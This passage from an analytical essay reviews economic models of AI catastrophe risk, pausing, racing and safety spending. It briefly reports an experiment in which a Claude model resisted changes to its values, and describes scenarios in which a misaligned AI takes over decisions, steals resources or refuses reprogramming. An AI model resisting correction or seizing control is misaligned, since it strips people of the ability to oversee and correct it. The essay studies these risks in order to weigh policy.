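Critics object mostly to the choice of whom to count. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for AI accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears an AI catastrophe will kill him before he reaches 65, so he belongs to the group whose interests the model is supposed to serve. Another critic describes the result as a deal that kills 97 percent of humanity to extend the lives of the other 3 percent. Defenders answer that 97 percent is only the threshold at which life expectancy starts to rise, and that the later models include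 some of the factors the simple one omits.

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, expects people to quote Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* in support of acceleration, although it assumes away "almost all moral and practical problems". The reply is that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible theory and is worth working out separately. Some readers go further than Bostrom and think the billions alive today should nearly always come before speculative benefits in the far future. In the forum version of the paper, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. He had also planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk, but set it aside.

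This dispute depends as much on medical progress as on ethics. The reference planner in Jones's model accepts a 29 percent risk if AI halves mortality, and Bostrom's much larger figures depend on AI nearly eliminating death from ageing. Anyone who doubts that AI would do this also has reason to doubt that a delay of a few years would do existing people much harm.

### Pausing early or late

Bostrom finds that the best plan under many settings is to move quickly to AI that matches people in all areas, then pause briefly before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". One argument for pausing late is that researchers may learn more about safety from an advanced system than from a primitive one.

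Gan tests this by moving a 12-month pause, in which all research compute goes to safety, to different points in the AI takeoff he models. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its results stay useful, the lab should pause at the start, which lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Tripling the productivity of safety research by the end of the takeoff doesn't change this, and it doesn't matter much if only half of what researchers learn at the start still applies to the final AI. If both are true, the best time to pause moves to month 9.2, which lowers the risk to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start.

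Bostrom's advice therefore holds in this model only if early safety work is less productive and later becomes largely obsolete, and even then it gains three percentage points. The gain could be bigger if early models taught researchers almost nothing. But anyone who plans a late pause has to be sure of stopping in time, because a few months before the end, the extra learning no longer makes up for the danger of the AI they already have.

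### Promising both safety and speed

Governments that slow their own developers also want to keep ahead of rivals. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a deadline without knowing how productive safety research is. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies combined, or about 1.6 percent each. The deadline requires each level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed.

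Without any safety knowledge, the final AI in his scenario has a state hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. Getting down to the ceiling takes 4.05 units of safety knowledge, the natural logarithm of 57. At the fitted productivity, a lab that puts all its compute into safety gains 0.236 units a month, so it needs 17.2 months. It has 30 months, 18 from a full-speed takeoff and 12 more that the deadline allows. Since 17.2 / 30 is 0.57, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as fitted.

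This is only a minimum, because a lab with all its compute in safety research isn't developing anything. Gan therefore proposes a practical policy called learn-then-replay. The lab puts all its compute into safety research for the first year, then follows its original development path exactly a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so the capability research that used to need half of it needs only an eighth, and the rest can stay in safety research. The policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The remaining risk of catastrophe is 8 percent at that productivity and 2 percent at the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan doesn't know whether any policy would work.

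Under this policy, customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. If the regulator can rule out any productivity below the fitted value, a version with 7.5 months of initial learning reduces the loss to 4.1 percent. That version leaves an 8 percent risk because it keeps less safety in reserve.

These thresholds stay at 0.57 and 0.69 when Gan lowers the full-speed risk, because he resets the ceiling each time to require the same one-year delay, and the final AI remains 57 times too dangerous. The last column applies his formula for the minimum to a case he leaves out, in which the regulator keeps the ceiling at 0.0492. The promise is then much easier to keep.

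| Full-speed risk | Gan's ceiling, per month | Minimum productivity with that ceiling | Minimum productivity with the ceiling fixed at 0.0492 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0492 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 25% | 0.0102 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.0037 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 5% | 0.0018 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

So the thresholds are independent of the forecast only if the regulator demands more safety when the danger is smaller. That might be reasonable, since the delay is one year either way, but it isn't obvious that a government would choose to do this.

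A monthly ceiling also limits total risk only loosely. A hazard of 0.0492 for 30 months adds up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than the 75 percent at full speed. The total is usually much lower, because the hazard is below the ceiling most of the time. But if safety research is weak, the lab has to move slowly near the ceiling for years. Gan finds that if safety research is half as productive as the fitted value, and full-speed risk is still 75 percent, a lab that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling takes 25 extra months and has a risk of about 82 percent. Under rules that fix how much compute goes to safety, the lab misses no deadlines, but the effect on risk is uncertain.

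All of this comes from working papers by one economist, who used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code. The scale of the results comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example and from Gan's assumptions about how danger and compute grow. He calls the magnitudes judgments, not estimates. With a slower, 36-month takeoff, the two thresholds become 0.50 and 0.59, and customers lose 43 percent of five years' service for the year of learning.

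### A rival that doesn't wait

The deadline represents a rival, whose own AI could also cause a catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. In the formula for the value of a month, a six-month pause lowers the risk from 75 to 57 percent, not counting any danger from the rival.

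Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, thinks a paused leader would have longer before a rival catches up. In his model, the rival starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress by copying the leader's methods. Once the leader stops, the rival has less and less to copy, so catching up takes 12 months. He fits the copying rate to the AI Futures Project's guess of about a year, so the 12 months isn't an independent finding. A rival with the leader's compute that relied only on its own research would catch up in 4.4 months.

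He then simulates both countries' development and reports the probability that either one causes a catastrophe. The paused countries keep doing safety research.

| Policy | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 87% |
| Leader pauses alone, at the best time | 29% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

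A 12-month joint pause leaves a 27 percent risk, hardly better than the 29 percent when the leader pauses alone for a year. The main advantage of an agreement in this model is that it allows a longer pause. A lone leader loses its lead after 12 months, so Amodei's second year would need the rival's cooperation.

The low risk estimates in the table depend heavily on Gan's assumption that once one country finishes its takeoff, neither country's AI poses a danger, for instance because the winner uses its AI to defend everyone. If the follower instead keeps developing AI with its own weaker safety research, the risk is 79 percent instead of 6.7 percent after a 24-month joint pause, and 94 percent when the leader pauses alone. The table therefore deserves little weight from a reader who doubts that the first superhuman AI would protect the world from the second.

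An agreement also has to deter cheating. In Gan's game, each country pays for monitoring and threatens to restart if it catches the other advancing in secret. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated later could advance faster. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to overtake the frozen leader. After 12 months of pausing it would need 8.6 months, and after 24 months it would need 5.7. As this time shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, until monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth.

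In his example, this happens at month 18.9 of a 36-month pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and a verified commitment by the follower to match the leader's safety research extends it to month 25.5. A 24-month pause may be easier to sustain, because by about month 17 too little time remains before the planned restart for a cheater to overtake the leader.

These dates come from invented national payoffs that assume a 40 percent risk from racing and a 10 percent risk from pausing. In Gan's own simulation, those risks are 80 and 2.3 percent. With these figures, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater win than restart the race, so its threat to restart doesn't deter cheating. The threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous, and cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4.

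### How pauses go wrong

Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. One worry is compute overhang, the stock of chips that builds up while nobody is allowed to use them to develop stronger AI. When the pause ends, developers could use all of them at once, and the takeoff could be much faster than without the pause. The AI Futures Project expects this danger when an international agreement ends.

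In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk from 75 to 70 percent, even if researchers learn nothing during it, because the lab waits while its AI is fairly harmless and then moves faster through the dangerous levels. If the pause starts after month 12.8, the risk rises. The reduction from an early pause relies on the assumption that transition risk depends only on how far capability advances, not how fast. If the hazard of an advance instead rises with the square of its speed, and matches Gan's at the original speed, the same early pause raises the risk to about 78 percent. Nobody has measured how speed affects the danger, so the model can't settle whether an overhang raises or lowers the risk.

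Researchers can also add to the overhang during a pause by finding better algorithms, which let the same chips produce a more capable AI. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, but the capability a developer can get from a run of that size keeps rising, so a pause that limited only the size of training runs could end with much stronger AI than it began with and no better protection. The agreement would therefore also restrict some AI research and have inspectors interview researchers. It might have to last for decades, until developers can build superintelligence safely.

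The effect of a pause also depends on how the paused lab uses its compute. In Gan's two-country model, a leader that pauses for 12 months and gives all its compute to customers leaves a 71 percent risk and loses its lead. If the same compute went to safety research, the risk could be as low as 29 percent. Inspectors would have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which is hard.

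Restraint fails worst when it leaves less careful developers ahead of the leader, or even level with it. Gan assumes that the follower's safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's at full speed. If the leader cuts its capability research to 0.85 percent of compute, it stays just ahead, but the takeoff lasts 47 months. The global risk is then 72 percent, with 59 percentage points coming from the follower.

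Rules that look good for one country can also be harmful once the other is included. A ceiling on monthly hazard lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 percent, but it raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling delays the leader near the end of the takeoff, when both countries have highly capable systems and each extra month with two of them is dangerous. Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research spread the delay over the whole takeoff and lower the global risk to 41 percent. Scher and colleagues conclude that a halt has to cover every country. They expect that without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would undo even a joint halt by the United States and China within a couple of years.

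## Assumptions about structure that matter more than the numbers

In the simulation of a 24-month joint pause, the risk is 6.7 percent if the danger ends once one country finishes its takeoff, and 79 percent if it does not. The numerical inputs are the same in both cases, and only an assumption about the model's structure differs. Other structural assumptions include how many decisions the planner makes, when the danger strikes, whether people can recover from the harm, and whether one planner or several rivals decide. Varying the growth rate or the discount rate will not show how much these assumptions matter, because changing a structural assumption means writing a different model.

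### One decision or many

Suppose AI brings growth of 10 percent a year and a hazard of 1 percent a year for ten years, and curvature is 2. The cumulative hazard is 0.1, so the chance of extinction is 9.5 percent. Under Jones's break-even rule, the planner refuses to use AI because this is almost twice the break-even risk of 4.9 percent. Under his run-time rule, with the same growth and hazard, the planner uses AI for 4.5 years and stops after a total risk of 4.4 percent.

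Two differences between the models could explain the result. The run-time planner can stop the AI, and the break-even planner cannot. Without AI, consumption also grows at 2 percent in the break-even model but doesn't grow in the run-time model. The next table separates these differences. In its middle row, the danger and the growth arrive year by year, and after the ten years consumption grows at the rate given at the top of the column.

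| What the planner can choose | No growth without AI | 2% growth without AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI for ever at a one-time risk of 9.5%, or no AI | Adopt (break-even risk 12.2%) | Refuse (break-even risk 4.9%) |
| Ten years of AI at 1% a year, or no AI | Adopt, but only just | Refuse |
| Any number of years of AI at 1% a year | 4.5 years | None |

The results differ between columns but hardly between rows. Jones's two models imply opposite policies here because their baselines differ. Whether the planner can stop affects only how much AI it uses.

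The freedom to stop at any time matters for some hazards. If consumption doesn't grow without AI, a planner who must use AI for ten years or not at all accepts hazards up to about 1.0 percent a year, while one who can stop at any time will start at any hazard below 1.67 percent. At 1.2 percent, for example, the first planner refuses AI and the second uses it for 2.9 years. With 2 percent background growth, the limits are 0.39 and 0.62 percent.

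A run-time model is appropriate only if people could switch the AI off and keep what it gave them. They could probably keep a vaccine that an AI designed, but not services that the AI itself provides, and *The Economics of p(doom)* describes an economy in which people can no longer maintain the machines they live on. Growiec and Prettner also expect any takeover of decisions by AI to be irreversible, because they think AI's capabilities would grow much faster than human abilities, even those aided by technology. For anyone who shares that expectation, the single gamble is the appropriate model. Organisations that withdraw an AI system after relying on it for several years could provide some evidence, if we measure how much of the gain survives.

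### When the danger arrives

Jones's break-even rule puts the whole danger on the day of adoption. Growiec and Prettner object that an AI could also fail later, and describe five ways in which one that has taken over the main decisions might end humanity:

- It gives no weight to human survival and uses up the energy and materials people need. They die at once.
- It pursues too narrow a version of human welfare, which leaves out something essential such as fresh water. People survive until the AI has the technology to do without it.
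- It pursues too wide a version, which includes something lethal, such as a new and addictive drug.
- The growth it produces has side effects that build up slowly, from pollution to a loss of purpose.
- It stops working after people have come to depend on it.

The two economists compare them by asking how much danger a planner would tolerate to raise growth from 1.75 to 30 percent, assuming a curvature of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent. The table gives their results and the same calculation for the reference planner, who has a curvature of 2, a combined discount rate of 2 percent and growth of 10 percent. The last row extends the method to a constant hazard.

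| When extinction comes | Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts | Reference planner accepts |
|---|---|---|
| At takeover, if at all | A chance of 0.28% | A chance of 4.9% |
| In year 50, if at all | A chance of 1.2% | A chance of 13% |
| At a known date, for certain | Year 196 or later | Year 152 or later |
| In any year, with a constant hazard | 0.0084% a year | 0.10% a year |

The limits within a column are nearly equivalent, although they look very different. A planner near the utility ceiling gets almost the same welfare every year, so extinction in year t destroys a fraction e^(−ρt) of the total. At a discount rate of 3 percent, this fraction is 0.22 for year 50 and 0.0028 for year 196. A 1.2 percent chance of extinction in year 50 and certain extinction in year 196 therefore each reduce expected welfare by about as much as a 0.28 percent chance of extinction today. A constant hazard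 m is equivalent to an immediate risk of m/(ρ + m), which is also 0.28 percent at the column's limit for m.

Growiec and Prettner's two versions with a rising hazard also fit this pattern. In one, the hazard rises with consumption towards an upper limit, and the planner tolerates a limit of up to 0.0088 percent a year, close to the constant hazard in the table. In the other, the hazard rises without limit with the logarithm of consumption, and they summarise the result as advice never to develop the AI. However, an approximate calculation with their inputs gives a tolerable hazard of 0.0044 percent in the first year, rising by about 0.00012 percentage points a year after that, so the planner still accepts a very small risk.

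For a planner near the ceiling, then, when the danger comes matters only through discounting, though that can be enough to change the advice. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10 percent by 2100. If all of it falls on the day of adoption, it is twice what the reference planner will accept. If it is spread evenly over 75 years and then ends, while growth stays at 10 percent, it is no worse than a 5.3 percent risk today, which is still slightly more than the planner will accept.

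The right date to assume for a catastrophe depends on how AI systems fail. An AI given bad goals from the start is most dangerous as soon as it has power, but one whose goals were right at first could become dangerous decades later if circumstances change and nobody can correct it. Growiec and Prettner cite a 2024 experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues observed a Claude model resisting changes to its values. The experiment is some evidence that the later failure is possible, but it doesn't show when that failure would happen.

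### Whether people can recover and learn

In all these models a catastrophe is final. If people could partly recover, the reference planner would accept much more risk. Suppose the disaster kills nobody but permanently halves everyone's consumption, after which growth returns to 2 percent. Welfare is then 300, compared with 325 without AI and 341.7 with an AI that goes well. The planner would adopt AI at any risk of disaster below 40 percent. That limit falls to 18 percent if the disaster cuts consumption to a quarter, and to 4.9 percent if it causes extinction.

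Recovery also allows people to learn from small failures. Suppose the planner thinks the extinction risk from full adoption is either 1 percent or 15 percent, with even odds. The average is 8 percent, so a planner who must decide today refuses. If a limited trial would reveal the true risk, the planner would adopt at 1 percent, for a gain of 13.25 units of welfare, and refuse at 15 percent. The expected gain from the trial is half of that, about 6.6 units, and the planner would hold it even if it carried a 1.9 percent chance of extinction.

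This supports adopting AI gradually if people learn along the way, or if the hazard falls more than proportionally with growth. Slowing down alone doesn't help in the run-time model, where halving both growth and the hazard leaves the total risk unchanged. If halving growth cuts the hazard to a quarter, the planner continues for 22 years instead of 4.5 and triples consumption, at a total risk of 5.3 percent.

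Growiec and Prettner doubt that trials can teach people how to solve the alignment problem. They argue that it has to be solved at the first critical attempt, because an AI that has taken control will not let anyone reprogram it. A modeller has to decide how much people can learn about strong systems from systems that are still too weak to take over. If failures in weak systems predict failures in strong ones, the learning model is right for at least part of AI's development. If strong systems fail in new ways, or if systems behave well only while they are weak, the single-gamble model is closer to the truth.

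Growth-risk models assign a probability to harm from a misaligned AI. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, instead treats that harm as a choice that depends on incentives. His AI gives human welfare no weight and wants resources that people own, which it can buy or steal. It would rather steal, but it trades if people can credibly threaten to punish theft.

He then weakens the human position step by step. If people can't punish the AI but can move to a rival, the AI takes less to avoid driving them away. If there is no rival but the AI is patient, it leaves people enough to keep producing, as a sensible autocrat would. If the AI has no long-term stake in humanity, people can threaten to produce only what they need to survive, and a patient AI then does better by paying in advance for what it wants. The worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish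 the AI nor leave it, and the AI is short-sighted.

If those three conditions were independent and each had a 50 percent chance, a 40 percent chance of a powerful misaligned AI would mean only a 5 percent chance of the worst outcome, about the reference planner's limit. These odds are invented, and people also do badly in Thompson's milder cases. More seriously, his argument requires that human output be worth something to the AI. Growiec and Prettner expect machines eventually to outcompete people at every kind of work. A threat to stop producing would then have no force, and the land and energy that people use might be worth more to the AI than anything they make. So the choice between the two models depends largely on what human labour will be worth once machines can do everything.

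### Where the ceiling on utility is

Curvature above 1 gives utility a ceiling, and that alone makes planners much more cautious. But models with the same curvature can differ greatly in how far people are from the ceiling. Jones sets this distance by valuing a year of life at 6 years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, which they interpret as subsistence, and measure today's consumption in multiples of that minimum.

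The risks that their planner tolerates at curvatures of 1, 1.5 and 2 all imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the minimum. With log utility (a curvature of 1), this makes a year of life worth 10.8 years of consumption, not very far from the figure Jones infers from the sums people pay for safety. At a curvature of 1.5 it is worth about 430 years, some 70 times Jones's figure, and at 2 it is worth about 47,000 years.

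If we instead set the minimum so that a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, and keep everything else the same, the tolerated risks change enormously.

| Curvature | Tolerated risk, published minimum | Tolerated risk, year of life worth 6 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 15.8% |
| 2 | 0.00115% | 7.8% |

The two economists conclude that with realistic risk aversion the planner would avoid AI in nearly all scenarios unless it were almost completely safe. Much of this caution comes from the minimum rather than from risk aversion. The minimum is the easiest of these structural choices to settle with evidence, because economists have measured what people pay to avoid small risks of death. Those estimates are uncertain by a factor of several but are far from 430 years of consumption.

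When utility has no ceiling, a model's advice can swing between extremes. With curvature of 0.7, growth of 30 percent and a discount rate of 1 percent, Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts any immediate extinction risk below 100 percent, because welfare with a successful AI is infinite. Yet it rejects an AI that is certain to cause extinction within 35 years. At a discount rate of 0.2 percent, welfare without AI is infinite too. The planner then rejects an AI that is certain to cause extinction eventually, no matter how late, and the comparison with an immediate gamble is undefined.

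### One planner or several rivals

A planner's advice is of limited use if AI developers are competing with each other. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, adds a rival to Jones's run-time model. Two teams choose how many years to run AI. The team that goes further wins, and the loser gets 70 percent of the winner's consumption. The leader starts with an advantage worth 1.8 years of AI use. To win, the leader must run AI for so long that the follower, by then rich and therefore cautious, would rather lose than add more risk.

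With log utility, 10 percent growth and a hazard of 1 percent a year, the planner runs AI for 40 years and humanity has a 67 percent chance of surviving. In Currie's race, the leader runs it for 139 years and the chance of survival is 25 percent. Expected utility is 4.9 in the race, 6.7 under the planner and 6 if nobody uses AI, so both teams would be better off without AI than in the race.

The thesis probably understates the effect, because its formula for the follower leaves out the extra growth from running AI longer than the leader. When we include it, the race lasts 239 years and the chance of survival is 9 percent. At a curvature of 2, the planner runs AI for 4.5 years and the corrected race lasts about 16, which raises the total risk from 4.4 to 15 percent. Expected utility in this race is 5.8, again below the 6 that people would have without AI.

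Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, does the same for an 18-month takeoff with three companies. Each company decides what share of its compute to put into capability research. Companies that arrive earlier have a better chance of winning a commercial prize worth half the industry's value, but a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the future profits of all three.

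Slowing down by a month reduces the cumulative hazard by an amount that Gan calls the value of a month. A common rule that maximises the companies' joint payoff keeps slowing research as long as this value exceeds r, their discount rate of 0.25 percent a month. A company that decides alone stops slowing much sooner, when the value reaches

N·r + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of companies, π is the prize's share of the industry's value and κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning it. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each company counts only one Nth of the danger it adds. The last term is the gain from taking the prize from the others. For three companies the sum is 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the threshold under a common rule.

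Gan then removes the two causes of racing one at a time. Compute, hazards and safety knowledge work the same way in every row.

| Who decides, and on what incentives | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three competing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Competing companies that each count all the danger they add | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
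| Separate companies with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Changing who decides reduces the risk from 75 to 6 percent. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the risk falls to 3.8 percent. Removing either cause of racing achieves much of this reduction, because each makes the other stronger. If only one company adopts the common rule's research share, its two rivals slow from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls only to 57 percent.

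The common rule differs from what a planner like Jones's would advise, because it leaves out customers' losses from the delay. Gan also assumes that companies put half their compute into capability research and chooses κ to match, so the model does not predict that they race. The prize accounts for whatever the other motives do not explain. If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, no value of κ makes that split the companies' best choice, and the latest AI Impacts median is 10 percent.

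Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting an industry into more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. In their model, firms in a market above a critical size race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them, which no single planner would do. But rivalry doesn't always increase danger. Gan describes work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. In Gan's own model, companies that publish every capability finding immediately slow to the pace of the common rule, because none can get ahead and each bears the full danger of its own research. He notes that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could also read the findings.

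In Gan's model, safety requirements reduce risk much more when combined with a common rule on speed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and outside audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. If audits raised every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the companies would put the remaining 75 percent into capability research, and the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

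Data could partly settle whether Gan's prize exists. His value of κ implies that a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. If customers switch quickly to whichever model is best, past leads should have little effect on later market shares, and the planner's model would be less misleading than it looks. Developers would still have the other reason to race, which is that they don't count the danger to everyone else.

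### The case for simple models

Growiec and Prettner defend their simple model by arguing that growth rates that varied over time or at random would make it much more complex without changing its main insights. Their utility function uses one parameter for both risk aversion and willingness to shift consumption between years, and they acknowledge that separating the two would be more rigorous. Currie also simplifies, aiming to show the most important forces in a race rather than describe it realistically.

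A small model has the advantage that anyone can trace a result back to the assumption that produced it. This makes it possible to see that four different-looking limits are the same limit, or that a subsistence level accounts for most of a planner's caution. A large simulation could contain the same assumption without anyone noticing. Extra structure also needs extra inputs, and in this field most of them would be guesses.

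Some results also hold across different structures. Suppose nobody can stop AI, but the planner can remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction by giving up a fixed share of consumption every year forever. With log utility and 30 percent growth, Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up 87.5 percent. The reference planner, with higher curvature and 10 percent growth, would give up 80 percent. The finding that the planner would give up a large share of consumption for safety is therefore much more robust than any figure for how much risk the planner would accept, although it doesn't show what that spending could achieve.

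If the model lets the economy grow by 2 percent a year without AI, every "adopt" in the first table becomes a refusal. This growth adds only one parameter, which economists can estimate from 150 years of data, so leaving it out for simplicity is harder to defend.

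## Carrying uncertainty through the model

After choosing a model's structure, a modeller still has to choose its parameter values, some of which could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Economists have several ways to test how much this affects the model's recommendation. These methods answer different questions, and people often interpret the result of one as if it came from another.

### Changing one input at a time

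The simplest method is to change one input at a time, keeping the others at their central values, and see how the recommendation changes. Jones does this with his model of safety spending. With his central inputs, the recommended spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. None of his variations brings it below 5 percent, which makes the case for large spending look robust.

But the method can't show what happens when two inputs are wrong together. Lowering either the mitigable share or the effectiveness of spending from 0.5 to 0.2 leaves optimal spending above 5 percent of GDP. Lowering both reduces it to zero, because the first dollar then buys an increase in the chance of survival worth only 55 cents.

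The method is still the best way to learn why a model behaves as it does, because it changes only one thing at a time. But it doesn't measure how likely any of the changes are.

### Break-even maps

A break-even map varies two inputs together and marks the line where the recommendation changes. Jones maps the combinations of inputs that justify spending at least 0.5 percent of GDP. He notes that a map for spending anything at all looks almost the same, because optimal spending rises steeply once the inputs cross the line. Near the line, a small error in an input can therefore change the recommended spending a lot.

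For a 1 percent risk ten years away, his condition for spending reduces to φ × −ln(1 − ξ) > 0.082, where φ is the share of the risk that can be mitigated and ξ is the fraction of that share that spending a year's GDP would remove. Making the time units in his equation consistent raises the right-hand side to 0.82.

| ξ | Smallest φ that justifies spending, Jones's equation | Smallest φ, matched units |
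|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | None |
| 20% | 37% | None |
| 50% | 12% | None |
| 80% | 5% | 51% |
| 99% | 2% | 18% |

Two people who disagree about φ and ξ can both use this map without supplying a probability. The area on each side of the line is not a probability, and the map holds every other input fixed.

A map also shows which inputs can offset each other. Jones's paper assumes a 1 percent risk and an elasticity of 0.01 (the percentage fall in risk from 1 percent more spending), and roughly estimates that spending 1.8 percent of GDP could be worthwhile. In slides from July 2025, Jones gets the same 1.8 percent with a risk of 0.1 percent and an elasticity of 0.1. The product of risk and elasticity is the same in both cases, although the assumptions reflect very different beliefs about AI.

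Growiec and Prettner use similar grids in *The Economics of p(doom)*, varying the growth rate under AI and the discount rate together. Their planner would give up more consumption to avoid a slowly rising extinction risk when growth is faster, and less when the discount rate is higher.

### Jones's 10 million simulations

In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws every input at random from a range, solves the model, and repeats this many times. Jones does it 10 million times with these inputs:

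| Input | Central value | Range, all values equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without safety spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Mitigable share, φ | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Effectiveness, ξ | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the danger | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Curvature, γ | 2 | Fixed |
| Yearly discount factor | 0.99 | Fixed |
| Weight on future people | 0 | Fixed |

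He then repeats the exercise with a wider range for the risk, and again with a planner who also counts the welfare of a future population as large as today's.

| | Mean optimal spending, share of GDP | Runs with no spending | Runs with at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Future people count | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk of up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

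With so many runs, random simulation error in the 33.1 percent is only about 0.015 percentage points. But the figure still depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it isn't the probability that the world should spend nothing.

Jones treats the averages as support for large spending in general. He told his business school, Stanford GSB (2026), that he couldn't give the exact number but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

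### The average of the best budgets and the best single budget

The mean of 8.1 percent is about half of the 15.8 percent that the central inputs give, even though the ranges are centred almost exactly on those inputs. This is because spending doesn't rise in proportion to the risk. With the other inputs at their central values, the planner spends nothing at zero risk, 15.8 percent at a risk of 1 percent and 23.2 percent at 2 percent. If the risk is equally likely to be zero or 2 percent, the best budgets average 11.6 percent, which is less than the 15.8 percent that is best at the average risk of 1 percent.

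A government should probably use neither figure. Lemoine and Rudik (2017), in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty*, point out that only the modeller is uncertain in a simulation of this kind. The planner in each run knows the true inputs before choosing, and the modeller averages the choices afterwards. Crost and Traeger (2013), in *Optimal climate policy*, call the result an averaged sensitivity analysis.

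A planner who has to choose one budget x before learning the inputs maximises expected welfare instead. The best budget satisfies

u′(y − x) = E[−δ′(x) × βV],

where E is the average over the possible inputs and the other symbols are those of Jones's spending model. The planner averages the benefits of the last dollar across all possible worlds, and compares that average with its cost. Solving this with Jones's ranges gives a third answer.

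| Range for the risk | Central inputs | Average of each run's best budget | Best single budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2% | 15.8% | 8.1% | 10.6% |
| 0 to 10% | 32.6% | 20.7% | 27% |

The best single budget is larger than the average across simulation runs because a planner who can't tell the worlds apart gives most weight to those where money saves the most lives. The average counts every run equally, whether spending in that world is useless or very valuable.

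For a more extreme example, suppose the risk has a nine-in-ten chance of being zero and a one-in-ten chance of being 10 percent, with the other inputs at their central values. The optimal budget is zero in nine runs out of ten and 39.5 percent in the tenth, so the average across runs is 4 percent. But the best single budget is 15.8 percent, the same as if the risk were known to be 1 percent, because the right-hand side is proportional to the risk and so only the mean risk matters.

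The budgets above use Jones's equation as published. If its units are made to match, the best budget would be zero in about 85 percent of his main runs, and the best single budget across all of them would also be zero. That single budget becomes positive once the mean risk passes about 2 percent, and it reaches 4.3 percent of GDP with risks of up to 10 percent. In slides from August 2025, Jones says it is straightforward to justify spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion. With matched units and his ranges for the other parameters, justifying that amount requires a mean risk of about 2.2 percent, which is above the top of his main range but well below the latest AI Impacts median of 10 percent.

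Choosing the best single budget still assumes that the planner never revises it. In climate economics, recursive models drop this assumption by letting next year's policy depend on what people have learned by then. According to Lemoine and Rudik, the simple average matches the right answer for today's policy only under restrictive conditions. One of these is that marginal utility falls linearly, which isn't true of standard utility functions. The error can go in either direction, so a modeller can't correct for it by adding a margin. Using a recursive climate model, Jensen and Traeger (2013) find in *Optimally Climate Sensitive Policy under Uncertainty & Learning* that uncertainty about how strongly temperature responds to greenhouse gases raises the best carbon tax today by about 25 percent.

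### Hidden assumptions in the ranges

The upper end of a uniform range is a strong assumption, even though the range looks neutral. Jones's main simulation caps the risk at 2 percent, which excludes the median answer in the AI Impacts surveys. Raising the cap to 10 percent adds 12.6 percentage points to mean spending. Among the assumptions he changes one at a time, only the inclusion of future people has a larger effect.

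Jones also draws each input independently. But if AI is most dangerous in the worlds where alignment is hardest, a high risk goes with a low mitigable share. In the extreme case, where the highest risk always comes with the lowest share, the best single budget falls from 10.6 to 7.6 percent. If high risks are instead the easiest to reduce, perhaps because they come from carelessness, it rises to 13.1 percent. The input ranges are the same in all three cases.

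In a model of whether to adopt AI, the more important link is between growth and risk. Drawing the two independently would produce many scenarios with explosive growth and hardly any risk, and those scenarios would dominate the average.

### Which input matters most

Variance-based measures use the same random draws to rank the inputs. The usual one is the first-order Sobol index,

S = 1 − E[Var(Y | x)]/Var(Y),

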